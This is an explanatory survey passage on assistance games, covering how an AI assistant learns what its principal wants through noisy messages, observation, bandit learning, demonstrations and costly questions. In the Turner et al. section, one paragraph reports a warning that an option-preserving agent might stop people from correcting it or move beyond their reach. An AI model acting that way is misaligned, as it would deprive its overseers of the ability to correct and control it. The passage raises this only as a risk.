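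The chance of a wrong majority shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each report. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, calculate this factor, ρ, for any kind of report that never settles the question on its own. If a report x has probability f_L(x) when one state is true and f_H(x) when the other is, then

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le 1}\ \sum_{x} f_L(x)^{t}\,f_H(x)^{1-t}$$

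The more the two distributions overlap, the closer ρ is to 1. For a bit that is wrong with probability ε, the minimum is at t = 1/2 and gives ρ = 2√(ε(1 − ε)), which is 0.8 when ε = 0.2. After many reports, the shortfall then shrinks on average by a factor of about 0.8 per report, so reducing it tenfold takes about 10 more reports. The same reduction takes between 4 and 5 reports when ε = 0.1, and about 26 when ε = 0.3.

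Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of channels unranked. Moscarini and Smith show that large samples almost remove this difficulty when there are finitely many states and actions. If two kinds of report have different values of ρ, every decision-maker prefers a large enough sample of the kind with the lower ρ to an equally large sample of the other. How large depends on the prior and the payoffs.

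With more than two states, the pair of states that is hardest to tell apart from the reports determines ρ. If two states produce identical reports, ρ for that pair is 1 and repeating the report doesn't help the assistant tell them apart. For example, principals with θ = 0.52 and θ = 0.9 both answer "paperclips", although the first would prefer the mixed batch.

Moscarini and Smith also prove that the value of one more report eventually falls exponentially, so the flat stretch that Radner and Stiglitz found can only come early. In the office-supplies example, a report with an error rate of 0.4 is worthless on its own, but two are together worth 1.9, because the assistant can expect 53.7 from obeying them when they agree.

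The last 0.28 is harder to get. Suppose the assistant already knows that the principal leans towards paperclips, and asks whether she would rather have the mixed batch. Only one such principal in nine would. If noise flips 20 per cent of these answers as well, a single "yes" raises the probability from 1/9 to only 1/3, and the assistant should still make paperclips. Three "yes" answers in a row raise it to 8/9, where the assistant is indifferent between paperclips and the mixed batch. The answers therefore have no value unless the principal gives at least four.

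All of this assumes that errors are independent from one answer to the next. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the principal has misread the question and will give the same wrong answer every time, the payoff from repeating the question levels off at 65.25, and the assistant would do better to rephrase it.

Noise also affects which words the principal should use. *Effects of noise on the grammar of language* analyses a sender with few words, where similar words are easier to confuse. The sender should give distinct words to meanings that would do more harm if confused, and may need to use words for extremes more often and words for average meanings less often. Suppose the office principal has three words in a fixed order. Each word gets through intact 80 per cent of the time and otherwise turns into a neighbouring word, with the middle word equally likely to turn into either of the others.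 If the middle word means "mixed batch", the pair can expect 64.1. If the middle word means "paperclips" and an end word means "mixed batch", they can expect at most 60.1, because the assistant sometimes makes staples for people who want paperclips, and paperclips for people who want staples. Even in the better arrangement, the principal should ask for the mixed batch less often than they would without noise, using it for a band of width 1/12 instead of 1/9.

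Repetition is a simple but inefficient code. Each report with an error rate of 0.2 can carry at most 0.28 bits, and naming the best batch takes 1.39 bits on average. Shannon's theory therefore implies that slightly more than five reports per batch can bring the payoff arbitrarily close to 67.78, compared with 64.9 from repeating one bit five times. This requires the principal to encode a long series of batches together, each with its own θ, and the assistant to wait for the whole series before decoding the first.

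### Preferences that arrive late

Suppose the principal needs her supplies soon, and they lose 10 per cent of their value each day. The assistant can make the mixed batch now for 50, or wait for a message that reveals θ exactly. If the message is certain to arrive in two days, waiting is worth 54.9, so the assistant should wait. If it will take three days, waiting is worth only 49.4, so the assistant should start at once. If the date is unknown and the message has the same chance of arriving each day, the assistant should wait only if that chance exceeds 5/16. Without the mixed batch the threshold falls to 2/9, because acting without knowing θ is then worth less.

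Often the assistant can do something useful before it learns what the principal wants. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a "delayed specification" assistance game. The assistant sees the state of the world but can learn nothing about the principal's goal until a random moment, when she reveals her whole reward function. They compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a customer, who can wait where he could quickly pick up many likely passengers, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

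Once the message arrives, the assistant simply follows the best policy for the goal it now knows. The difficult part is what to do beforehand. Turner and colleagues prove that the expected payoff, scaled to a value per step, splits into two terms:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{i}\,\bar R(s_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,t+1}\,\mathrm{POWER}(s_t)\big]$$

Here t is the step at which the message arrives, s_i is the state at step i, and R̄(s) is the reward of state s averaged over the assistant's prior. POWER(s) measures how well an assistant in state s could serve a goal it had just learned, averaged over the same prior. The first term counts the reward the assistant collects before the message arrives. The second counts how well placed it is to serve the goal once it learns it, so an action with high average reward may be a mistake if it leaves the assistant unable to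 serve some plausible goals well.

The balance depends on the delay. If the message may never arrive, the assistant's best option is to maximise the average reward, as it would with no communication. If the message arrives at the start, only the second term remains, and the assistant's plan for the waiting period makes no difference. With no discounting, only the assistant's flexibility when the message arrives matters.

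Problems with hidden goals are generally very hard to compute, but this one becomes manageable when the message has a fixed probability p of arriving at each step. The assistant can then treat the waiting period as an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{*}_{R}(s)\big]$$

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ, where V*_R(s) is the best payoff attainable from s under the goal R. The more likely the message is to arrive soon, the more weight the assistant gives to its readiness for it. If the assistant knows only the average waiting time, Turner and colleagues recommend setting p to one divided by that time, which adds the fewest further assumptions.

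The researchers tested the formula on two small gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares. In one, an agent heading for its goal could irreversibly push a crate into a corner. In the other, the agent could bump into a pacing human. One agent pursued only the stated goal. The other used attainable utility preservation, an earlier method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other, randomly chosen goals. After ten of the twenty steps, the researchers switched each agent to the best policy for a goal it had not seen before.

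The cautious agent scored higher on 780 of 1,000 random goals in the crate world but on only 493 in the other world, and the researchers were unsure why the results differed. It had a large advantage in both worlds when the hidden goal included a penalty for the side effect. When the researchers reversed that goal to make the side effect desirable, the cautious agent lost very little. The method was designed to avoid these side effects, so the random goals are a more demanding test, and they clearly support the method only in the crate world.

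Keeping options open can also mean acquiring power. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach easily. Their theorem does not cover this danger, because in their game the message arrives at a random time that the assistant cannot affect. When the assistant can affect the channel, a policy that keeps many goals within its reach could still be bad if it makes the principal's message less likely to get through.

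## How close can the assistant come by only watching?

Many principals send no message, but an assistant that sees one walk towards a door or open a folder may work out what she wants. Her actions are then the channel, and her usual way of pursuing each goal is the code. She is not trying to inform anyone (acting partly to teach has its own drawbacks), so the assistant can learn only what her behaviour happens to reveal.

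### The helper-action model

The hidden-goal model of Fern and colleagues covers this situation, but it also allows cases where the user acts so badly that her actions reveal little about her goal, where she ignores useful help, or where the assistant does harm. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) excludes these cases with a narrower "helper-action" model. For every action the user could take, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as opening a door that she would otherwise have to open herself. At each step the assistant picks one helper action, and then the user acts. If the help suits an action that she considers good for her goal, she accepts it and the pair earns 1. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway, and the pair earns nothing.

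An assistant that knows the goal can offer acceptable help at every step, so it earns m over m steps. The remaining gap is therefore the number of times the user turns help down.

Fern and Tadepalli propose a myopic policy, which looks only at the next step and never acts in order to learn:

1. List the goals that are consistent with everything the user has done so far.
2. Give each goal on the list its prior probability, and ignore the rest.
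3. For each helper action, add up the probabilities of the listed goals for which the user would accept it.
4. Offer the helper action with the highest total.
5. Watch what the user does, cross off the goals that it rules out, and start again.

This uses less information than a full Bayesian update, which would also favour the goals that made the observed action more likely. The policy still does well because each refusal at least halves the prior probability left on the list. Suppose the assistant offers help with action a and the user does b instead. If the goals that favour a had at least half of the list's probability, her refusal eliminates them all, and at most half remains. If they had less than half, the goals that favour b also had less than half, because a had the highest total. Only goals that favour b can stay on the list, so less than half remains.

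After n refusals, the goals on the list hold at most 2⁻ⁿ of the prior probability. The true goal g never leaves the list, so its own prior probability P(g) cannot exceed 2⁻ⁿ, which means that n is at most log₂(1/P(g)). Averaging over the goals gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{refusals}]\;\le\;\sum_g P(g)\log_2\frac{1}{P(g)}=H(P)$$

where H(P) is the entropy of the prior. With 16 equally likely goals the entropy is 4 bits. The list shrinks from 16 goals to at most 8, then 4, 2 and 1, so the user refuses help at most four times, whether the task takes ten steps or a thousand. Over 100 steps, the assistant earns at least 96 per cent of what an omniscient one would. If one goal has probability 1/2 and the other fifteen share the rest equally, the bound on the average falls to about 2.95.

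The assistant may learn nothing from an accepted offer, for example when every remaining goal calls for the same next step. When that happens, not knowing the goal doesn't lower its payoff at that step. The assistant loses payoff only when it also learns something, so it can do well without ever seeking information.

The actual loss depends on how the paths to the goals branch. Suppose the user reaches one of 16 goals by making four left-or-right turns. The assistant has an even chance of guessing each turn correctly, so under any policy the user refuses two guesses on average and may refuse all four. Fern and Tadepalli use such a tree to prove that no policy can guarantee an average below half the logarithm of the number of goals, and they leave the remaining factor of two as an open problem. Suppose instead that the 16 goals are rooms along a corridor, 15 behind side doors and one at the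 end. If the assistant always guesses that the user will walk straight on, she refuses at most once, because the door she takes reveals her goal.

The entropy bound is an average, and a user with an unusual goal may refuse help more often. If the prior gives her goal a probability of 1/1,000, she may refuse up to nine times. To protect her, the assistant can treat all goals as equally likely. No user then refuses help more than log₂|G| times, where |G| is the number of goals, and the assistant does not need to know the prior. With 16 goals, this guarantees at most four refusals for every user, but it gives up the lower average bound of 2.95 in the uneven case. If the assistant instead uses an inaccurate prior Q, the expected number of refusals is at most H(P) + KL(P‖Q), where P is the true distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q), measures how far Q is from P and is zero if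 they agree.

Finding the best policy is much harder than finding this nearly optimal one. Fern and Tadepalli prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected payoff is PSPACE-complete in the hidden-goal model, even if only the user's behaviour is random. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that they are harder than NP-complete ones. The proof relies on users whose actions reveal practically nothing about their goals until it is too late to help, which Fern and Tadepalli admit is unrealistic. But the problem is also PSPACE-complete in the helper-action model if the environment is random.

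Some special cases are easier. If the user has only one acceptable action for each goal in each situation, the myopic policy is optimal on average. If the environment is also deterministic, a program can quickly find the policy with the fewest refusals in the worst case. Finding that policy becomes NP-complete if the user can choose among even a small fixed number of equally good actions.

### Watching real users

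Fern and colleagues tested assistants of this kind on 12 computer science graduate students. The assistants used a more general rule than the myopic policy above. They estimated how much each of their actions would help under each possible goal, then averaged the estimates over the posterior. They initially assumed that users act almost optimally, and some versions refined this model as they watched.

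In the first game, the user crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch an object and had to open a door before each move, unless the assistant had already opened the right one. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent of the user's actions, since the user always had to open the first door herself. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent. The watching assistants saved 51 and 55 per cent, much more than random opening but well below what an assistant that knew the goal would have saved.

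In the second game, users cooked one of eight dishes while an assistant fetched and mixed ingredients, and the savings were 54 and 64 per cent. Fern and colleagues give no figure for an omniscient assistant in this game, so the remaining gap is unknown. Some users in the door game stuck to a fixed route whatever the assistant did. Under the helper-action model, users accept any help that suits their goal, but people with strong habits may not.

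A third test, with simulated users, replayed 810 requests to open or save a file among 226 folders. An existing tool suggested three folders once and ignored the user's response. Fern and colleagues' assistant treated a click elsewhere as evidence and revised its suggestions. It also considered every folder, including those the user had never opened. Together, these changes reduced the average number of clicks from 1.37 to 1.23.

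The entropy bound is of little use when there are very many goals. If every house in the Minecraft game were equally likely, the bound would allow about 1,330 refusals, which is more than the 1,100 cells in the building space. Real houses have a regular structure, so a few blocks can reveal a great deal. But help can now do harm, because each misplaced block reduces the shared reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm responded to this penalty by building almost nothing. Their method trains a neural network to predict the goal and the player's next actions, then uses these predictions to plan. With its help, a simulated player needed 179 actions per house instead of 245.

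Human players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average. They gave 4.0 to an expert human assistant and 1.7 to a program trained to imitate one. The way this assistant learned from corrections impressed players. When it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

### A principal who is still learning

So far the principal has known what she wants. But someone rearranging a desk may be trying out layouts to see which she likes, and an assistant that treats her first attempts as settled preferences will misread her. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a principal who is still learning what she likes. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses among N options, or "arms". Each arm gives a random reward whose average the player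 does not know at first. In the assistive version, the principal requests an arm each round, and the assistant sees the request but may pull a different arm. The principal then sees which arm was pulled and the reward, but the assistant never sees the reward. Regret in this setting is the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time.

If the principal already knows her favourite arm and only makes random slips, the assistant can pull the arm she has requested most often. As long as she requests the best arm more often than any other, the assistant's expected regret stays finite however long the game lasts. If she starts without knowing which arm is best, her own regret must in general grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, and an assistant that sees only her requests cannot do better.

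The same assistant can fail badly with a principal who is learning. Suppose she knows the value of one arm and tries a better one, which disappoints her the first time. If she always requests whatever has done best so far, she returns to the familiar arm and keeps asking for it. The assistant concludes that she prefers that arm and pulls it forever, so the pair loses the difference in value between the two arms in every round. A better assistant makes her try each arm again at ever longer intervals and otherwise pulls the one she has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the average regret per round then falls to zero, provided that she requests the arm with the best record so far more often than any other.

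### How much her actions must reveal

Chan and colleagues also calculate the least information that the assistant needs. Let J be the best arm, with all N arms equally likely to be best at the start, and let X be everything the assistant has seen the principal request. Suppose the assistant picks a wrong arm with probability at most f. Someone who knew X, and therefore the assistant's choice, could learn J from two further facts: whether the choice is right, which takes at most 1 bit, and, if it is wrong, which other arm is best, which takes at most log₂N bits. The second fact is needed only a fraction f of the time. This is the reasoning behind Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

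$$H(J\mid X)\le 1+f\log_2 N$$

Before the assistant sees anything, its uncertainty about J is log₂N bits. The information that the requests carry is the reduction in this uncertainty, so

$$I(J;X)=\log_2 N-H(J\mid X)\;\ge\;(1-f)\log_2 N-1$$

With N = 1024 arms and an error rate of f = 0.1, the requests must carry at least 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 bits about which arm is best. If each request were only a "yes" or "no", the assistant would need to see at least eight of them. The limit is weak when there are few arms. With four arms and the same error rate, it is 0.8 bits, and with two arms it is never above zero, whatever the error rate.

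The principal cannot reveal what she has not yet found out. Her requests carry information about the best arm only through the rewards she has seen, so they cannot contain more bits of information about the best arm than about those rewards. An assistant that never lets her try most of the arms therefore cannot reliably identify the best one, however clearly she expresses herself.

### Why a poor learner can be a good partner

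*Win-stay-lose-shift* is a simple strategy for arms that give a reward of either 1 or 0. The principal requests the same arm again after a 1 and switches to another at random after a 0. On her own, she never settles on one arm. If one of two arms gives a 1 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, she leaves the better arm after one pull in ten on average and the worse arm after one in two. In the long run she spends a sixth of her time on the worse arm, which lowers her average reward by about 0.067 per round compared with always choosing the better one.

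If the principal requests the same arm again after a reward of 1 and a different arm after a reward of 0, an assistant that knows this strategy can infer every reward from her next request. It then has the same information as a player who sees the rewards directly, so it can follow the best learning strategy and use her requests only as reports of the rewards. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the regret of an optimal learner. A more sophisticated principal may be harder to help, because a single surprising reward may not change what she requests.

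Chan and colleagues tested this by training neural networks as assistants in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds. A win-stay-lose-shift principal had an average regret of 3.5 with help, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Across 12 strategies, regret with an assistant tended to be lower when the first five requests carried more information about the best arm (correlation −0.82). This is strong evidence for the pattern among these artificial learners, but it does not show how people learn.

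The assistant also has to know what kind of learner it is watching. The table shows the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with having no assistant.

| Principal's strategy | Assistant knows the strategy | Assistant assumes she already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Request the best arm so far, but a random one a tenth of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
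| Thompson sampling: request each arm with the probability that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: favour promising but uncertain arms, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index: the optimal strategy for an endless game with discounted rewards | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the assistant wrongly assumed that the principal already knew her preferences, the pair did worse than the principal would have done alone in four of the five cases. The loss of 0.71 in the last row instead reflects imperfect training, because an assistant can always copy the principal's requests and do exactly as well as she would alone. Some wrong assumptions did little damage. An assistant trained for the first strategy in the table improved the results of every principal except the one already using the Gittins index.

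Win-stay-lose-shift is less attractive if the assistant cannot override the principal's requests. When the two took turns pulling arms, each of the principal's reports was also a real pull, so poor choices counted toward the total reward. Strategies that revealed more were still generally easier to assist.

Experiments with people also suggest that a machine that learns well is not always a good teammate. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) paired people with AI agents that made suggestions, and found that an agent's performance alone did not necessarily predict how well the team would do. An agent slightly better than its human partner could greatly improve her results, but one only as good as she was could make them much worse.

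### Learning how much worse the other options are

Sometimes the assistant needs to know more than which arm is best, because the favourite may become unavailable. A principal who has settled on her favourite reveals very little about the other arms, since her choices look the same whether the second-best arm is nearly as good or useless. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows that the way she abandons the other arms can reveal their values. If the observer knows her learning algorithm, the time at which she gives up on an arm is a clue to how bad it looked.

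How often she tries the arm limits this information. Guo and colleagues prove that, when she pulls it n times on average, no observer can guarantee an average error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many pulls. An efficient learner pulls a bad arm only about log T times in T rounds, so the faster she learns, the less accurate the observer's estimates are. The observer also needs her choices to depend on her rewards. If she explores at random for a fixed period and then commits to one arm, the observer learns which arm she prefers but not how much worse the others are.

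An observer may be able to recover the principal's opinion of the options more easily than the truth about them. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study a principal who chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on her current estimates. An observer with good estimates of those probabilities can infer how much better she currently thinks one arm is than another. This works only while she is still exploring. Once she almost always chooses the same arm, many different beliefs would produce almost the same behaviour, and a small error in the estimated probabilities leads to a large error in the inferred beliefs.

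### Changing what the principal can do

An assistant that only watches may still be able to set the choices its principal faces, and so learn more from them. Suppose the office principal has a machine that makes either 50 of each product or 90 paperclips, whichever she chooses. She picks the paperclips whenever θ is above 5/9. The assistant learns nothing new from watching her repeat this choice. But if it can change the size of the paperclip batch to n, her cutoff moves to 50/n. With 100 paperclips the cutoff is 1/2, with 80 it is 5/8, and with 67 it is about 3/4. A principal who takes the 100 paperclips, refuses the 67 and takes the 80 must have a θ between about 0.63 and 0.75. The assistant can roughly halve the remaining range each time by picking a batch size that puts the cutoff near the middle.

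Inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring someone's reward function from her behaviour, has the same difficulty with fixed environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour does not determine the reward. The first is that multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes what the person does. No experiment can therefore reveal the scale or zero point of her rewards, but neither matters for helping her. The second is that a single environment may not offer the choices that would distinguish two reward functions. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design any environment can remove this second ambiguity with only a logarithmic number of experiments.

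Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, apply this idea to an assistant that works alongside the person. At the start of each episode the assistant commits to a policy, such as which doors in a maze it will unlock. The person sees this policy before she responds, so in choosing it the assistant also designs the environment in which she acts. If the assistant can create any environment and she always responds optimally, her response to one well-chosen policy is enough to determine her reward function, apart from its scale and starting point.

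The assistant may still need more than one episode to learn everything. The environment that would reveal the reward function depends on that function, so the assistant does not know which environment to create, but it can use one episode to check whether a particular guess is right. For learning from scratch, Kleine Büning and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps track of every reward function consistent with the person's past responses, picks one at random and acts as though it were true. Her response then either fits the guess or helps rule it out. The average regret per episode falls to zero if she responds optimally and if her response can expose any guess that leads to poor cooperation.

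In simulated mazes, the assistant unlocked two doors at a time while its partner steered a cart towards three rewards whose locations only the partner knew. After a few episodes, the assistant had much lower regret than one that had watched the partner respond only to its first policy. When the partner made mistakes, watching it in new environments was also more informative than watching it for longer in the same one. However, the partner was a program that knew the assistant's whole plan in advance, which people rarely do.

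Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how quickly such learning can proceed. Their learner has a fixed set of environments and may ask an expert to act in any of them. It first asks for demonstrations in each, then repeatedly picks the environment it expects to be most informative. Its loss in the worst environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. After the first phase, this rate does not depend on the number of environments. The theorem assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how randomly the expert acts. A wrong assumption about the randomness only adds an error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

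In a test with 100 random mazes, choosing the most informative maze from the start achieved the same accuracy with 20 demonstrations as trying the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the initial phase, which the theorem covers, needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the faster one. Choosing between environments didn't help when they all revealed the same things about the reward.

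The learner often chose mazes that nobody could solve. If the expert wanders at random because she can't reach any goal, the learner can infer that she values all the squares she can reach equally. Villin and colleagues count the demonstrations but not what the expert loses in an unsolvable maze, whereas the regret in Kleine Büning and colleagues' experiments includes the episodes in which the assistant is still learning. The second measure is the right one for an assistant whose principal has real work to do.

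## What changes when communication has a cost?

The principal may have to do her own work less well to show what she wants, and answering questions takes up her time. Since she and the assistant share one payoff, a loss to either counts against both. A message is worth sending only if the improvement in the assistant's choice outweighs the loss from sending it.

### Acting less well in order to show more

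In the original office-supplies game, the principal makes two items before the assistant makes its batch. She can make two paperclips, worth 2θ to her; two staples, worth 2(1 − θ); or one of each, worth 1 for any θ. If she were working alone, one of each would be a best choice only at θ = 1/2.

But the assistant is watching. If it follows two of a kind with 90 more of that kind, and one of each with the mixed batch, her choices lead to these totals:

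- 92θ for two paperclips,
- 92(1 − θ) for two staples,
- 51 for one of each.

Making one of each gives the highest total when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same range in the optimal joint policy. At θ = 0.49, for example, the principal gives up 0.02 by making one of each instead of two staples, but the assistant's batch is worth 50 to her instead of 45.9.

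| How the principal chooses her two items | Her items | Assistant's batch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if she were alone | 1.500 | 67.500 | 69.000 |
| One of each for θ between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1.444 | 66.667 | 68.111 |
| One of each for θ between 41/92 and 51/92 | 1.494 | 67.778 | 69.272 |
| As if alone, with θ known to the assistant for free | 1.500 | 67.778 | 69.278 |

With the optimal policy, the principal gives up about 0.006 on average to raise the value of the assistant's batch by about 0.278. A principal who makes one of each too often, as in the second row, does worse than one who ignores the assistant. When θ is between 51/92 and 5/9, she would like the mixed batch, but she would lose slightly more by showing it than she would gain.

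The more the principal's own work matters, the less often she should use it to communicate. If she could make N items of one kind or N/2 of each, the range of preferences for which she should make some of each would have a width of 10/(N + 90). That width is 1/9 when her work has no value (N = 0) and 1/18 when she makes as much as the assistant does (N = 90).

An assistant that learns from demonstrations usually assumes that the demonstrator is doing the task as well as she can. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that this assumption can be wrong, even when the demonstrator knows that the assistant makes it. If she made one of each, such an assistant would infer that θ is exactly 1/2. It would be slightly wrong about θ but still make the right batch, so she gains by departing from the behaviour it expects.

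### One planner for two parties

The optimal joint policy is easy to find in this example, but problems in which several parties act on different information are generally extremely hard to solve. The known general methods can take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game reduces to a problem for a single planner.

The planner sees the state of the world and everything the two parties do, but not θ. At each step it gives the assistant an action and gives the principal a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. She takes the action for her own θ, and the planner uses it to update its beliefs about θ. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which one agent must plan without seeing the whole state. Each state is a pair (s, θ), so the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states. For every joint policy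 in the game, the planner has a policy with the same expected reward.

The reduction works because θ is the only thing one party knows and the other doesn't, and the principal learns it once, at the start. Even if θ could take only eleven values, the planner would still have 3¹¹, or 177,147, rules to choose from for the principal's first move in the office-supplies game. The planner also needs both parties to follow its instructions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit is unrealistic when one party is a person.

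### Demonstrations that teach

For larger problems, the same paper offers an approximation. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the world, with θ as the weights, and that the robot estimates θ by matching the features in a demonstration. The principal then picks the demonstration τ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^{2}$$

φ(τ) lists how much of each feature the demonstration contains, and φ_θ lists how much the robot would expect to see if θ were the true value. The first term is the reward she collects during the demonstration. The second penalises demonstrations that would mislead the robot, and η sets how much reward she will give up to avoid misleading it. When η = 0, she gives an ordinary expert demonstration.

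Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared expert and instructive demonstrations on a simulated grid, using 500 random reward functions and either 3 or 10 features. A simulated principal steered the robot for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random place and acted on what it had learned. On a map with two areas of high reward, the instructive demonstration visited both, while the expert demonstration went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else.

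After instructive demonstrations, the robot had lower regret relative to an informed robot and estimated the reward function more accurately, with both 3 and 10 features. These differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Regret was lowest when the robot assumed that the principal was fairly competent but imperfect. It learned nothing from her if it assumed that she acted at random, and if it assumed that she was perfect, many reward functions predicted the same path and she had no way to tell it which was hers.

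The principal in these tests was a program with access to the robot's learning rule, and the researchers tuned η beforehand. The results show how much a skilled teacher can gain, but real users may not teach as well.

### Speaking up unasked

Sending a message can also take a principal time or effort without making her own work any worse. Suppose that telling the assistant "paperclips" or "staples" reduces her payoff by c, and that the assistant makes the mixed batch if it hears nothing. She should ask for paperclips only if 90θ − c is more than 50.

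With c = 5, the principal stays silent when θ is between 7/18 and 11/18, and the pair's expected payoff is 63.6 after costs. If the assistant instead asked every principal "paperclips or staples?" at the same cost, the expected payoff would be 62.5. At c = 20, asking everyone would cost more than it gains, but letting the principal choose whether to speak would still raise the expected payoff from 50 to 54.4. No principal would find speaking worthwhile once c reaches 40.

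The principal does better than a questioner because she already knows θ, so she incurs the communication cost only when the message matters to her. Her silence also conveys information without that cost, but the assistant must know how to interpret it, and a principal who is merely busy may be silent at any θ.

### When is a question worth asking?

An assistant that can't count on its principal to speak up must decide when to ask questions. It should ask a question q if VoI(q) > c(q), where VoI(q) is the value of information when the messages are the answers to q, and c(q) is the cost of asking. "Paperclips or staples?" has a value of 17.5, so the assistant should ask it if the cost is below 17.5.

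Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, used this approach for a simulated car on a crowded highway. The car did not know its driver's preferred speed, lane or following distance. At each step it estimated the value of asking her to choose between two actions, such as slowing down or overtaking on the right, and it asked the best such question if the value exceeded a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper picks the best action separately for each possible set of preferences, which would make every question worth exactly zero under exact updating. The description in words matches the standard formula.)

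Twenty-two people tried this method and two others, with five trips for each. In one of the other two, the car asked whenever it was very unsure how good its best action was.

| | Asks when the value is high | Asks when uncertainty is high | Asks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Same question at consecutive steps | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
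| "Asked at the important decision points", out of 7 | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The speed figures cover only the participants who cared more about speed than about their lane. The first two methods did not differ significantly on the other four ratings, including how well the car drove. The researchers set the threshold to produce the number of questions they wanted, so the study measures how well the car chose its questions but not the cost of interrupting a driver.

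### Questions that are worthless on their own

The rule can fail when the assistant may ask more than one question. Suppose that in the office-supplies example the assistant can ask about direction ("paperclips or staples?") and about strength, where a preference now counts as strong if θ is below 4/9 or above 5/9. The strength question is still worth nothing on its own, but it is worth 0.28 after the principal has said "paperclips", because one in nine principals who give that answer would prefer the mixed batch.

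If the assistant judges one question at a time, it will first ask about the direction of the principal's preference. If it intends to ask about both direction and strength, it would do better to ask about strength first. When the preference is weak, the assistant already knows to make the mixed batch and doesn't need to ask the second question.

| Plan | Average number of questions | Payoff before costs | Net, at 0.25 per question | Net, at 1 per question |
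|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 1 | 67.50 | 67.25 | 66.50 |
| Direction, then strength | 2 | 67.78 | 67.28 | 65.78 |
| Strength, then direction if strong | 1.89 | 67.78 | 67.31 | 65.89 |
| "Are 90 paperclips best?", then, if not, "staples or the mixed batch?" | 1.56 | 67.78 | 67.39 | 66.22 |

At the lower cost, the last plan is the best of the four, even though its first question is worth 17.22 on its own, less than the direction question's 17.5.

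These differences are small, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead can also stay silent when it should ask. Suppose asking about the direction of the principal's preference costs 19 and asking about its strength costs 0.1. Neither question alone is worth its cost, so the assistant asks nothing and gets 50. But if it learned that the preference was strong, the direction question would be worth 20. Asking about strength first, and then about direction only if the preference is strong, yields 50.8 after costs.

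Cohn and colleagues warn that picking the most valuable question at each step does not generally produce the best series of questions, because each answer changes the value of later questions. They can avoid this problem when the number of questions is fixed in advance. A series of n questions with k answers each can end in at most kⁿ ways, so it can't be worth more than the best menu of kⁿ decisions. The assistant finds that menu first, then narrows it down by asking questions about sets of decisions.

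With 20 possible decisions and three yes-or-no questions, the menu has eight items and there are 125,970 menus to compare. Adding the most helpful decision each time, the greedy method, takes 132 comparisons. Cohn and colleagues show that the 63 per cent guarantee for greedy menus carries over to the series. That guarantee depends on submodularity (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010, *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*), which means that an option adds less to a menu the more options the menu already contains. Separate questions don't have this property, because the strength question gains value after the direction question.

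A fixed number of questions also prevents the assistant from stopping early to save money. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) instead treats the whole conversation as one planning problem, in which the hidden state is the person's utility function and the actions include the questions. A computer can work out the plan in advance and then respond quickly during the conversation. The plan has to be approximate because utility functions and questions can both vary continuously.

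### Choosing questions by information or by payoff

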